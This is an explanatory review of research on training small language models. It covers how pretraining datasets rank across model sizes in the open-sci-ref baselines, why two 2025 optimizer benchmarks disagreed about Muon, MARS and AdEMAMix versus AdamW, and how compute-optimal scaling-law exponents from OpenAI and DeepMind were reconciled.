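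The table uses this formula for models of roughly similar size, with their average scores on the 11 benchmarks in version 0.02:

| Model | Tokens, trillions | Operations, 10²¹ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-sci-ref, FineWeb-Edu | 0.3 | 3.06 | 57 |
| Hugging Face, FineWeb-Edu | 0.35 | 3.57 | 54 |
| Open-sci-ref, Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1 | 10.2 | 67 |
| DCLM-1B | 4 | 33.6 | 66 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 4 | 40.8 | 52 |
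| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11 | 112 | 66 |

Open-sci-ref matches SmolLM2 with one-eleventh of the computation. Nezhurina and colleagues present this as context, not as a controlled comparison, since the models differ in much more than data. The 11 benchmarks also don't test mathematics or programming, which were both part of SmolLM2's training.

EuroLLM, a model for European languages, scores five points below the FineWeb-Edu baseline despite using 13 times as much computation. In version 0.01, Nezhurina and colleagues took this as evidence that mixing languages can greatly weaken a model's problem solving. They withdrew that reading in version 0.02 because EuroLLM differs from their models in many other ways. A warning about scaling trends remains. Suppose two labs each train a small model and a large one with ten times the computation. Both large models score 72, but the small ones score 66 and 52.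 The second lab's trend looks more than three times as steep, though neither of its models outscores the first lab's. Comparing both labs' models with a common reference shows that the second lab's small model was weak.

The formula leaves out the part of attention's work that grows with the context window. Nezhurina and colleagues include this part when they report hardware speed, as 12 × layers × context length × width for each token. It adds about 24% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 70% for the 0.13-billion one, so the axis understates the small models' computation most. The omission also affects the comparison with Hugging Face's run, which had a context window half as long and used 17% more operations by the simple formula but only about 5% more by the fuller one.

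### Ranking datasets at four sizes

For version 0.01, Nezhurina and colleagues trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on eight datasets. Nemotron-CC-HQ, which includes synthetic text, came first, followed by DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The order at the top was stable across sizes, and the gaps widened as the models grew. CommonCorpus came last, as they had expected, because it was a raw multilingual pool not filtered for training.

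Version 0.02 gives figures for this stability. The researchers ranked the datasets at each size after 300 billion tokens and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a dataset's two ranks and *n* is the number of datasets. If two neighbors among six datasets swap places, the sum of *d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.943. The median ρ for the six established datasets in this analysis was also 0.943, and the rankings at 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters were identical.

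MixtureVitae, a newer dataset made mostly of openly licensed text with a large share of instructions and worked reasoning, was the exception. It ranked eighth of nine datasets at 0.13 billion parameters, seventh at 0.4, fifth at 1.3 and fourth at 1.7, so a researcher who tested it only on the smallest model would probably have dropped it.

Some of this depends on which benchmarks go into the average. At 1.7 billion parameters, most datasets produced models that scored close to chance (25%) on MMLU, because the harness requires a letter as the answer and many small models haven't learned that format. Many also scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which is chance for its five options. Nemotron-CC-HQ and MixtureVitae contain text that resembles such questions, and models trained on them scored much higher on both benchmarks. Averaged over all 11 benchmarks, the trillion-token Nemotron model leads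 the FineWeb-Edu one by about seven points. Without MMLU and CommonsenseQA, it leads by two. The match with SmolLM2 holds in both averages.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested this systematically by leaving out one benchmark at a time:

| Dataset | Average at 1.7B | Rank | Range of ranks with one benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| DCLM | 59 | 2 | 2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 57 | 3 | 3–4 |
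| MixtureVitae | 56 | 4 | 3–7 |
| HPLT-2.0 | 56 | 5 | 4–5 |
| SlimPajama | 55 | 6 | 5–6 |
| Pile | 54 | 7 | 6–7 |
| Comma-0.1 | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| CommonCorpus, English part | 47 | 9 | 9 |

The top two and bottom two datasets are secure against this change, but the middle five are within three points of each other. The test doesn't cover variation between seeds. The ranking also applies only to one recipe, tuned on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and another dataset might do better with its own settings. The researchers deliberately didn't retune for each dataset, because the most heavily tuned one would then have had an advantage.

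### Reusing the baselines

According to the group's figures for the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy, training all four sizes on 300 billion tokens takes about 13,500 A100 GPU-hours. Anyone with a new dataset can train the four models on it once and compare the results with the published runs, instead of also training a full set on every older dataset. The open-sci collections on Hugging Face sort the version 0.01 models by dataset.

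In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) used the baselines this way, keeping the architecture and training settings and changing only the data. They trained separate models for 50 and 300 billion tokens so that each run had its own learning-rate schedule. Their dataset had only 211 billion tokens, so the longer runs repeated some of the text. Several of them had also worked on open-sci-ref, so this isn't yet a test of whether outsiders can follow the protocol.

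They reported that MixtureVitae surpassed FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. In version 0.02 of the baselines, FineWeb-Edu is ahead by 57 to 56 because its reference score has risen by almost two points since then.

Other groups still build their own fixed setups. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) trained 2.15-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from each of four datasets, separately for each language. They chose benchmarks using criteria like those of Qian and colleagues, such as a final score above chance. Those criteria would probably exclude MMLU with lettered options for most of the open-sci-ref models. That would remove noise, but also a test on which Nemotron-CC-HQ and MixtureVitae have a real advantage. The HPLT and open-sci-ref scores can't go in one table because the tokenizers, token budgets and sets of tests differ, even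 though both groups trained with Megatron-LM and tested with the same harness.

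## Two optimizer studies of 2025 that ranked the same methods differently

Nezhurina and colleagues changed the data while keeping one training recipe, whereas optimizer studies change the optimizer and keep the data and model fixed. In 2025, a group at Stanford and a group at EPFL in Switzerland each compared eleven optimizers on small language models. The Stanford group ranked Muon and similar optimizers above MARS, while the EPFL group ranked MARS and AdEMAMix above Muon.

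### How AdamW and Muon change a model

After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which shows for every parameter how a small change would affect the loss. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter: *m*, the average gradient, and *v*, the average squared gradient. It then changes the parameter *w* as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

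Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the square root of *v* makes the step sizes similar for parameters with large and small gradients.

AdamW treats every parameter separately, but most of a model's parameters belong to matrices. Muon works on a whole matrix at once. Any matrix *M* of average gradients is a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In mathematical notation, *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths. Muon sets them all to about one and uses *UV*ᵀ as the update. For example:

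$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{AdamW, first step: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Muon: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

*M* combines two patterns. In the first, which has strength 3, all four entries move in the same direction. In the second, which has strength 1, the diagonal entries move in the opposite direction to the other two. On the first step, AdamW keeps only the sign of each entry, so its update contains only the first pattern. Muon's update contains both patterns at equal strength.

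Computing *UV*ᵀ exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Each round changes every singular value σ to 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵. After five rounds, singular values of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.71 and 0.68, so a ninefold difference nearly disappears.

Muon updates only the matrices inside the layers, and AdamW updates the other parameters, including the embeddings. Muon's developers first tested it in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in fast training. SOAP, another matrix-based method, rotates the gradient so that its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, applies AdamW's rule there and rotates the result back. AdEMAMix and MARS work on single parameters, as AdamW does. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower running average of the gradient, and MARS adds a correction meant to reduce random noise in the gradient.

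### What a speedup measures

Researchers usually express an optimizer's advantage as a speedup, which compares the number of tokens that two optimizers need to reach the same loss. The Stanford group first fitted a curve to AdamW's loss after *D* tokens,

$$L(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta,$$

then took another optimizer's final loss and calculated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to reach it. Suppose that β is 2.5, *B* is 0.3 and AdamW reaches a loss of 3.000 after 10 billion tokens (all invented). An optimizer that reaches 2.986 with the same tokens has a speedup of 1.1, because AdamW would need 11 billion. One that reaches 2.950 has a speedup of 1.4. The whole range from a slight advantage to a large one is less than 0.04 in loss, so a small fault in the AdamW baseline can create or hide a speedup.

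### The Stanford study: weak baselines

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, first published in 2025 and revised in October 2026) lists ten recent optimizers whose developers claimed speedups over AdamW. The claimed speedups ranged from 1.4 for SOAP to 3 for one other optimizer, and most were 2. Several of the developers had compared their optimizer with an AdamW baseline whose settings were copied from GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate of that baseline, it became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which alone could account for a claimed speedup of 2.

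Sophia's developers had tuned the learning rate of their AdamW baseline. Sophia was one of the optimizers with a claimed twofold speedup. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with shuffled text. In the Stanford setup, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below 500 million parameters.

To give every optimizer a fair chance, Wen and colleagues tuned each one in three phases:

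1. For six combinations of model size and training length, they changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing improved.
2. They identified the settings whose best value changed with model size or training length, and tuned only those for six more combinations. AdamW had four such settings and Muon had one, the learning rate.
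3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size improved on the formula's choice by no more than 0.003.

In one example from the first phase, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. That drop is two and a half times the gap that gave a speedup of 1.1 in the invented example. Changing one setting at a time can miss a better combination of two, so the procedure doesn't guarantee the best settings, but it is the same for AdamW and its rivals.

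The models had 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio. No method had a speedup above 1.4 against the tuned baseline, though the paper gives the limit as 1.5 in one passage. Matrix-based methods reached about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million parameters, while methods that treat parameters singly, including MARS, averaged below 1.2. Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, overtook it at eight times.

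At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1, and the gain in benchmark scores disappeared. With the longest training, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and Muon 67.0%.

### The EPFL study: AdEMAMix and MARS ahead

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also set out to replace scattered claims with a controlled comparison. They trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU-hours. The two studies have six optimizers in common: AdamW, Lion, MARS, Muon, SOAP and Sophia. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the direct contradiction is about MARS.

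| | Stanford | EPFL |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 124 to 720 million |
| Training text | Web pages, code and mathematics | Web pages (FineWeb) |
| Sequence length | 4,096 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Batch size | Tuned, at least 0.4 million tokens | Fixed in advance, from 16,000 to 2 million tokens |
| Settings for longer runs | Tuned again or predicted by formula | Mostly kept from a run near the Chinchilla ratio |

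With the smallest models and batches of 16,000 tokens, Muon with weight decay was best in the shortest runs, and AdEMAMix was best in longer ones. AdEMAMix also led with batches of 131,000 and 262,000 tokens. On the 720-million-parameter model, with batches of one million tokens, AdEMAMix came first and MARS second, both well ahead of the other optimizers. In that setup, SOAP beat AdamW in shorter runs but fell behind it in the longest.

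Semenov and colleagues also investigated why the SOAP paper had reported a clear win over AdamW. They used a similar model size, a batch of two million tokens and the same amount of training, and compared the SOAP paper's settings with their own. The SOAP paper's settings included almost no weight decay, a final learning rate of 10% of the peak, and a penalty term called z-loss in the training objective. With more weight decay, a final learning rate of 1% of the peak and no z-loss, AdamW did better than SOAP. Because one group produced both rankings with the same software, this is stronger evidence that the setup affects the ranking than a comparison between laboratories would be.

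Weight decay also mattered for Muon. The original version did not apply it to the layer matrices. A later version, D-Muon, did and performed much better at all three model sizes tested, so "Muon" refers to at least two methods with different results.

### Why the rankings differ

Wen and colleagues discuss the EPFL results and suggest several causes, on the basis of what they call an "initial investigation".

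Wen and colleagues' main explanation for the different rankings is that the EPFL group did most of its tuning with batches of 16,000 and 131,000 tokens. Gradients from small batches are noisier, and MARS and AdEMAMix reduce noise, so they expect these methods to have an advantage with small batches and to lose it with large ones.

The EPFL results contradict this for MARS. It did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens, beat AdamW at 131,000 only in short runs, and ranked second at 262,000 and one million. MARS's developers had used batches of about 490,000 tokens. The 720-million-parameter comparison, in which MARS beat Muon by a wide margin, used a batch well above the Stanford minimum, so small batches can't explain that result.

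Other work confirms that batch size can change a ranking. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared Adam, Lion, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, an older matrix-based method, and retuned each at every batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens. (Kaiyue Wen also led the Stanford study.) SOAP had the lowest loss up to one million tokens, by as much as 0.012. At two million it was third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. A matrix-based method was best at every batch size, but the paper did not include MARS or AdEMAMix. Nobody has repeated the disputed comparison at several batch sizes.

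Dang and colleagues also tested 216 formulas for converting Muon's settings from one batch size to another. The best formula for language models left the learning rate unchanged and raised the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For image models, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size worked better. A group that tunes at one batch size and converts the settings by formula may therefore put one of its optimizers at a disadvantage.

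Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying Shampoo*, trained ten seeds for each setting. They reported perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss, and the last column below converts the gap back to loss:

| Parameters | Tokens, relative to Chinchilla | Batch size | AdamW | Muon | Muon's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 million | 1× | 64 | 27.09 | 25.89 | 0.045 |
| 320 million | 1× | 256 | 27.74 | 25.68 | 0.077 |
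| 320 million | 8× | 256 | 20.93 | 20.67 | 0.013 |
| 1.5 billion | 1× | 256 | 15.96 | 15.11 | 0.055 |

AdamW did better with the smaller batch and Muon with the larger, so a study with only one batch size favors one of them. The third row is consistent with the Stanford finding that the speedups of matrix-based methods grow with training length. AdamW's loss falls very slowly late in training, so even a small gap in loss can correspond to many tokens.

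**Learning rates.** Wen and colleagues found that models with 520 million parameters needed learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008, while the EPFL group mostly used 0.001 to 0.002. The appendix to the EPFL study lists what the group tried for its 720-million-parameter model:

| Optimizer | Rates tried for the layer matrices | Best | Separate rate for the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0005, 0.001 | 0.001 | No |
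| AdEMAMix | 0.001, 0.002 | 0.001 | No |
| MARS | 0.003 | 0.003 | Yes |
| SOAP | 0.001 | 0.001 | No |
| Muon, original | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| D-Muon | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.005 | 0.001 | No |

The table supports the objection for AdamW and SOAP. AdamW's best rate was the highest on its list, so a higher one might have been better, and SOAP had only one rate. The EPFL group tried 0.001 and 0.005 for both optimizers on the 583-million-parameter model, and both did better at 0.005. The objection doesn't apply to D-Muon, because the group tried five rates up to 0.005 and got the best result at 0.001.

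Wen and colleagues tuned one learning rate for Muon's matrices and another for the embeddings, and they report that this improved its results. In the EPFL study, the original Muon had two rates but no weight decay on the matrices, D-Muon had the weight decay but only one rate, and MARS had both. The missing feature in each version of Muon could have put it at a disadvantage to MARS, but not to AdEMAMix, which had one rate and still came first. This is a conjecture, because neither group has run the EPFL comparison with a version of Muon that has both features.

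Wen and colleagues trained on 128 of Google's TPU chips, which they equate to about 12 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The TPUs are fully used only with batches above about 0.4 million tokens. Wen and colleagues infer that the EPFL group used one to eight H100s, where smaller batches are practical. On this account, the hardware affected the ranking by limiting the choice of batch size. That is a plausible reason for the groups' different batch sizes, but it doesn't explain why MARS did well with a large batch.

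Their account leaves out the sequence length and the training text, which also differed between the studies. Eschenhagen and colleagues attribute a related disagreement, about SOAP and Muon, to details of the setup that can distort a comparison. For example, Shampoo has a small constant, similar to AdamW's ε, that many researchers leave at its default value. In the group's own runs, one version of Shampoo did slightly worse than Muon with the default and better with a tuned value.

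Later work supports each group's claim that its leading method beats AdamW. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which proposes a rival optimizer, reports that AdEMAMix improved on AdamW even when AdEMAMix was not tuned. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, reused the Stanford group's published AdamW settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model and again got a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW. Both 2025 groups released their code, so a third group could test MARS, AdEMAMix and a fully tuned Muon in one setup.

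### Equal tokens or equal time

A speedup in tokens is useful only if the optimizer itself doesn't take too long. The speedup in time is

$$\text{speedup in tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens per second with the new optimizer}}{\text{tokens per second with AdamW}}$$

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared AdamW and Muon on a single A100 GPU. They trained two language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and two small image models. For each model, they tried 23 combinations of settings per optimizer, then ran the best one with five seeds. In each pair of runs, AdamW and Muon started from the same initial weights.

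With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal time, it won on the image models but lost on both language models:

| | 17.7 million parameters | 33.6 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Muon's reduction in test loss, equal data | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| AdamW's advantage in final validation loss, equal time | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Muon's tokens per second, relative to AdamW | 38% | 47% |
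| Share of training time spent in the optimizer, AdamW | 9% | 9% |
| Share of training time spent in the optimizer, Muon | 63% | 56% |

The 0.7% advantage could be due to chance. At 38% of AdamW's rate, Muon would need a speedup in tokens of more than 2.6 times to break even, and no method in the Stanford study came close.

Muon's extra work per step hardly depends on the batch size, while the rest of the computation grows with it. Akhtar and colleagues used batches of only 4,096 tokens. If the smaller model trained with 100 times as many tokens per batch, about the Stanford group's minimum, Muon's extra work would lengthen each step by less than 2%. (This estimate assumes that the optimizer's time per step stays the same.)

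Large training runs don't get the full benefit because they divide each batch among many GPUs, and the overhead depends on the size of each GPU's share. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) puts the typical overhead at 10 to 20%. Wen and colleagues compared optimizers by tokens because earlier work had reduced the overhead of matrix-based methods to under 10%. At 1.2 billion parameters, however, the speedup in tokens is about 1.1 times, so even a 10% overhead would cancel it.

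Timings also vary between codebases. Semenov and colleagues timed their optimizers on one GPU with batches of 8,192 tokens and found little difference in speed, except that SOAP was slower on larger models. Akhtar and colleagues' Muon runs took more than twice as long per step as their AdamW runs. They used Muon's reference code and warn that their equal-time ranking does not apply to larger models or faster code. In a single run, reducing the rounds of matrix multiplication from five to three cut training time by 22% and raised the average loss over the run by 0.7%.

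### Does the advantage shrink as models grow?

The Stanford group fitted curves to its AdamW and Muon runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters. But Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models of eight billion parameters and more. Very large batches worsened AdamW's results but not those of Muon or SOAP. However, the Nvidia group chose learning rates so that every optimizer made updates of about the same size, which is a weaker safeguard against an unfair comparison than tuning each optimizer separately.

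Stanford researchers developed Hyperball with colleagues at Princeton and Tsinghua to try to keep Muon's advantage from shrinking. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) observe that modern models rescale the numbers passing between layers, so for many weight matrices only the direction affects the output, not the size. A step of length 1 turns a matrix of length 10 by about 0.1 radians, but one of length 20 by only 0.05. Weight decay keeps the matrices from growing and so indirectly determines how fast they turn.

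Hyperball fixes the size *R* of each matrix instead. If *u* is the update from AdamW or Muon and "norm" means rescaling a matrix to length 1, then

$$W \leftarrow R \cdot \text{norm}\big(W - \eta R \cdot \text{norm}(u)\big)$$

The learning rate η now directly sets how far each matrix turns.

On models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay gave a speedup of about 1.1 times over AdamW. Muon with Hyperball gave 1.2 to 1.3 times, and the gain grew as training went from one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio. Parts of the paper describe the 20 to 30% as a gain over Muon with weight decay, but the researchers calculated it from AdamW's loss curve. The gain over Muon with weight decay is roughly 9 to 18%. In the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun, which uses short runs, Muon needed 3,325 steps to reach the target loss both with and without Hyperball.

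At eight billion parameters, a Hyperball run ended with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW run's. The researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand, a weakness that the first Stanford study criticized.

Hyperball also makes fair tuning easier. When Wen, Dang and colleagues changed the depth or width of a model, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball and by a factor of 2 to 4 with weight decay. Settings tuned on a small model are therefore more likely to suit a larger one.

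### What a fair comparison has to fix

A paper should first specify the method completely, including which parameters the new optimizer updates, which ones AdamW handles, and whether weight decay applies to both groups. In Akhtar and colleagues' two language models, Muon updated only 27% and 42% of the parameters, because embeddings make up a relatively large share of such small models.

Every optimizer needs its own search, and the paper should publish the values tried. Using the same settings for all is not neutral. In the Stanford study, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, and doubling SOAP's learning rate was enough to erase its lead over MARS. An equal number of trials doesn't guarantee fairness either, since some optimizers are harder to tune. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how much worse a randomly chosen combination of settings was than the best of the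 23:

| Combinations tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

With one or two attempts, Muon's results will often look worse than they should. Akhtar and colleagues also extended their lists of values when the best value was at the end of a list. Doing the same would have helped with AdamW's learning rate in the EPFL study.

The comparison should cover several batch sizes, with the optimizers retuned at each, as well as several model sizes and training lengths. It should use the final loss, because the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls. Low weight decay, for example, can make the loss fall quickly at first and then level off too high.

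Runs must be repeated with different seeds because the gaps between optimizers are so small. In Eschenhagen and colleagues' runs with 320 million parameters and the larger batch size, the standard deviation of AdamW's loss across seeds was about 0.01. A difference of that size could be mistaken for a speedup of nearly 1.1x, and it is three times the improvement that Wen and colleagues required before they accepted a new setting.

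The results should include both the number of training tokens and the training time, along with the hardware, the batch size per GPU and the optimizer's share of the training time. Readers with other hardware can then estimate whether a method that needs fewer tokens would also save them time.

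## Scaling laws: why two labs' formulas disagreed, and loss forecasts published in advance

The Stanford optimizer study calculated its speedups from a fitted curve that predicts the loss from the number of training tokens. A scaling law adds model size as a second variable, so developers can use it to decide how large a model to train and on how much text. A common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

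Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. Researchers train many models of different sizes and look for the values of *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β that best match the final losses. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that the loss falls along a power-law curve, which becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

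Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated 1.8172 for *E*, 482.01 for *A*, 2,085.43 for *B*, 0.3478 for α and 0.3658 for β. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives

$$1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530$$

Doubling the model or doubling the tokens lowers this to about 2.45 in either case.

### Two rules for the same compute budget

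By the 6*ND* estimate of training compute that open-sci-ref uses, a larger model gets fewer tokens on a fixed budget. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI worked out the best split in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did so again in 2022, with a very different result. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, put both rules in the same form, where *N*\* is the best model size for a budget of *C* operations:

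$$\text{OpenAI: } N^* = 1.6 \times 10^9 \left(\frac{C}{8.64 \times 10^{19}}\right)^{0.88} \qquad \text{DeepMind: } N^* \propto C^{0.5}$$

When the compute budget doubles, the best model under OpenAI's rule is 84% larger and trains on only 9% more tokens. Under DeepMind's rule, model size and token count both grow by 41%, so the ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter. OpenAI also published an adjusted rule, in which model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, meant to correct for the large batches in its experiments.

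The table applies the rules to 3.06 × 10²¹ operations, the budget of open-sci-ref's 1.7-billion-parameter run:

| Rule | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 37 billion | 14 billion | 0.4 |
| OpenAI, adjusted | 18 billion | 29 billion | 1.7 |
| DeepMind | 5 billion | 101 billion | 20 |

OpenAI's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. DeepMind tested its own rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. This result settled which rule to use but did not explain why the two labs had measured such different exponents.

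### Removing the gap step by step

Porian and colleagues first tried to replicate OpenAI's result. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two datasets. OpenWebText2, with about 30 billion tokens, resembles OpenAI's training text, and RefinedWeb, with about 600 billion, resembles about half of DeepMind's. The team copied OpenAI's batch size and learning-rate schedule but used an architecture based on Llama, so this was not an exact reproduction of the experiment.

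They set 12 compute budgets, each twice the one before, and found the model size with the lowest loss at each. The exponent is the slope of a line through these best sizes on logarithmic axes. They then corrected one suspected problem at a time, using over 900 training runs in all:

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
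| OpenAI's settings | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate lowered over each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

OpenAI's compute count left out the model's last layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The layer's size is the model's width times the vocabulary size. With a width of 128 and a vocabulary of 50,000 (invented figures), it has 6.4 million parameters, which can be most of a tiny model. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Because the error was greater for small models, the line relating the best model size to the amount of compute came out too steep.

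OpenAI's learning-rate warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so its training would end less than a tenth of the way through the warmup. The small models did better with many more tokens because the extra tokens let them finish the warmup. Porian and colleagues set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

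DeepMind had suspected that OpenAI's fixed learning-rate schedule caused the discrepancy. The schedule ran for 131 billion tokens, but none of the best-performing models in the new experiments trained on more than 10 billion, by which point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Giving each run a full schedule matched to its own length changed the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. It also lowered the loss, by more at larger budgets, so decay is useful even though it hardly affects the best split between parameters and tokens.

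**Optimizer settings.** With OpenAI's batches of 524,288 tokens, the same 5-million-parameter model would finish in about 190 steps. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate on models with up to 108 million parameters and used a formula to set them for larger models. They also had to tune how quickly old values decay in AdamW's running average of squared gradients, because the noisier gradients of small batches need more smoothing. The final exponent on RefinedWeb was within 0.6% of DeepMind's 0.5. The exponent of 0.518 on OpenWebText2 suggests the settings carried over, since Porian and colleagues tuned them only on RefinedWeb.

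They also explained OpenAI's adjusted exponent of 0.73. When they kept the tuned optimizer settings but went back to the old compute count and the long warmup, they got 0.717.

These experiments used far less compute than DeepMind's. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the result towards the ratio they found. They think this unlikely, because the untuned settings had favored higher ratios at small sizes and tuning specifically for those ratios would have gained little. Pearce and Song, working independently with models of up to 5 million parameters, also identified the last layer and the learning rate as causes, but did not find the warmup problem.

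One disagreement remains, over OpenWebText2, where DeepSeek's researchers measured an exponent of 0.578 and Porian and colleagues measured 0.518. DeepSeek attributed its exponent to the quality of the dataset, but Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs went through this small dataset more than once.

The full set of runs to estimate one exponent with a fixed schedule took 1.54 × 10²⁰ operations, about a twentieth of open-sci-ref's single 1.7-billion-parameter run. A university group could therefore repeat the runs, and Porian and colleagues released their code, data and checkpoints.

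### DeepMind's third estimate

DeepMind's own estimates also disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways: varying the number of tokens for models of fixed size, varying model size at fixed amounts of compute, and fitting the formula at the start of this section to all the runs. The first two methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI, calculated that the fitted formula implied about 70.

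To redo the fit, they needed the results of individual runs, which they took from a figure in DeepMind's paper that showed each run as a colored dot. They converted the figure to a format that stores the position and color of every dot, then read the model size and compute from the position and the loss from the color. The color scale had 256 steps, so the recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five with unusually high losses and very little training text.

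Fitting the formula to the other 240 runs gave very different values. Comments in the source file of DeepMind's paper also contained more precise versions of the published numbers. Setting the marginal gain from parameters equal to the marginal gain from tokens gives the best split,

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad 6ND = C$$

and the last two rows of the table apply this to Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations:

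| | DeepMind, as printed | DeepMind, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Fit to the 240 runs (log-likelihood, higher is better) | 562 | 838 | 880 |
| Best model size | 33 billion | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

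Rounding caused much of the error. Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, which adds roughly 0.04 to the predicted loss. In the optimizer studies, a gap of that size separated a slight speedup from a large one. Anyone who checked the published formula against their own runs would have found a mismatch that their training did not cause.

The unrounded formula still fit worse than the new one. After Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version, DeepMind's authors confirmed that this was because their fitting program minimized the average error over all the runs instead of the sum. Averaging makes every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the improvements became small enough to meet the program's stopping condition before it had finished.

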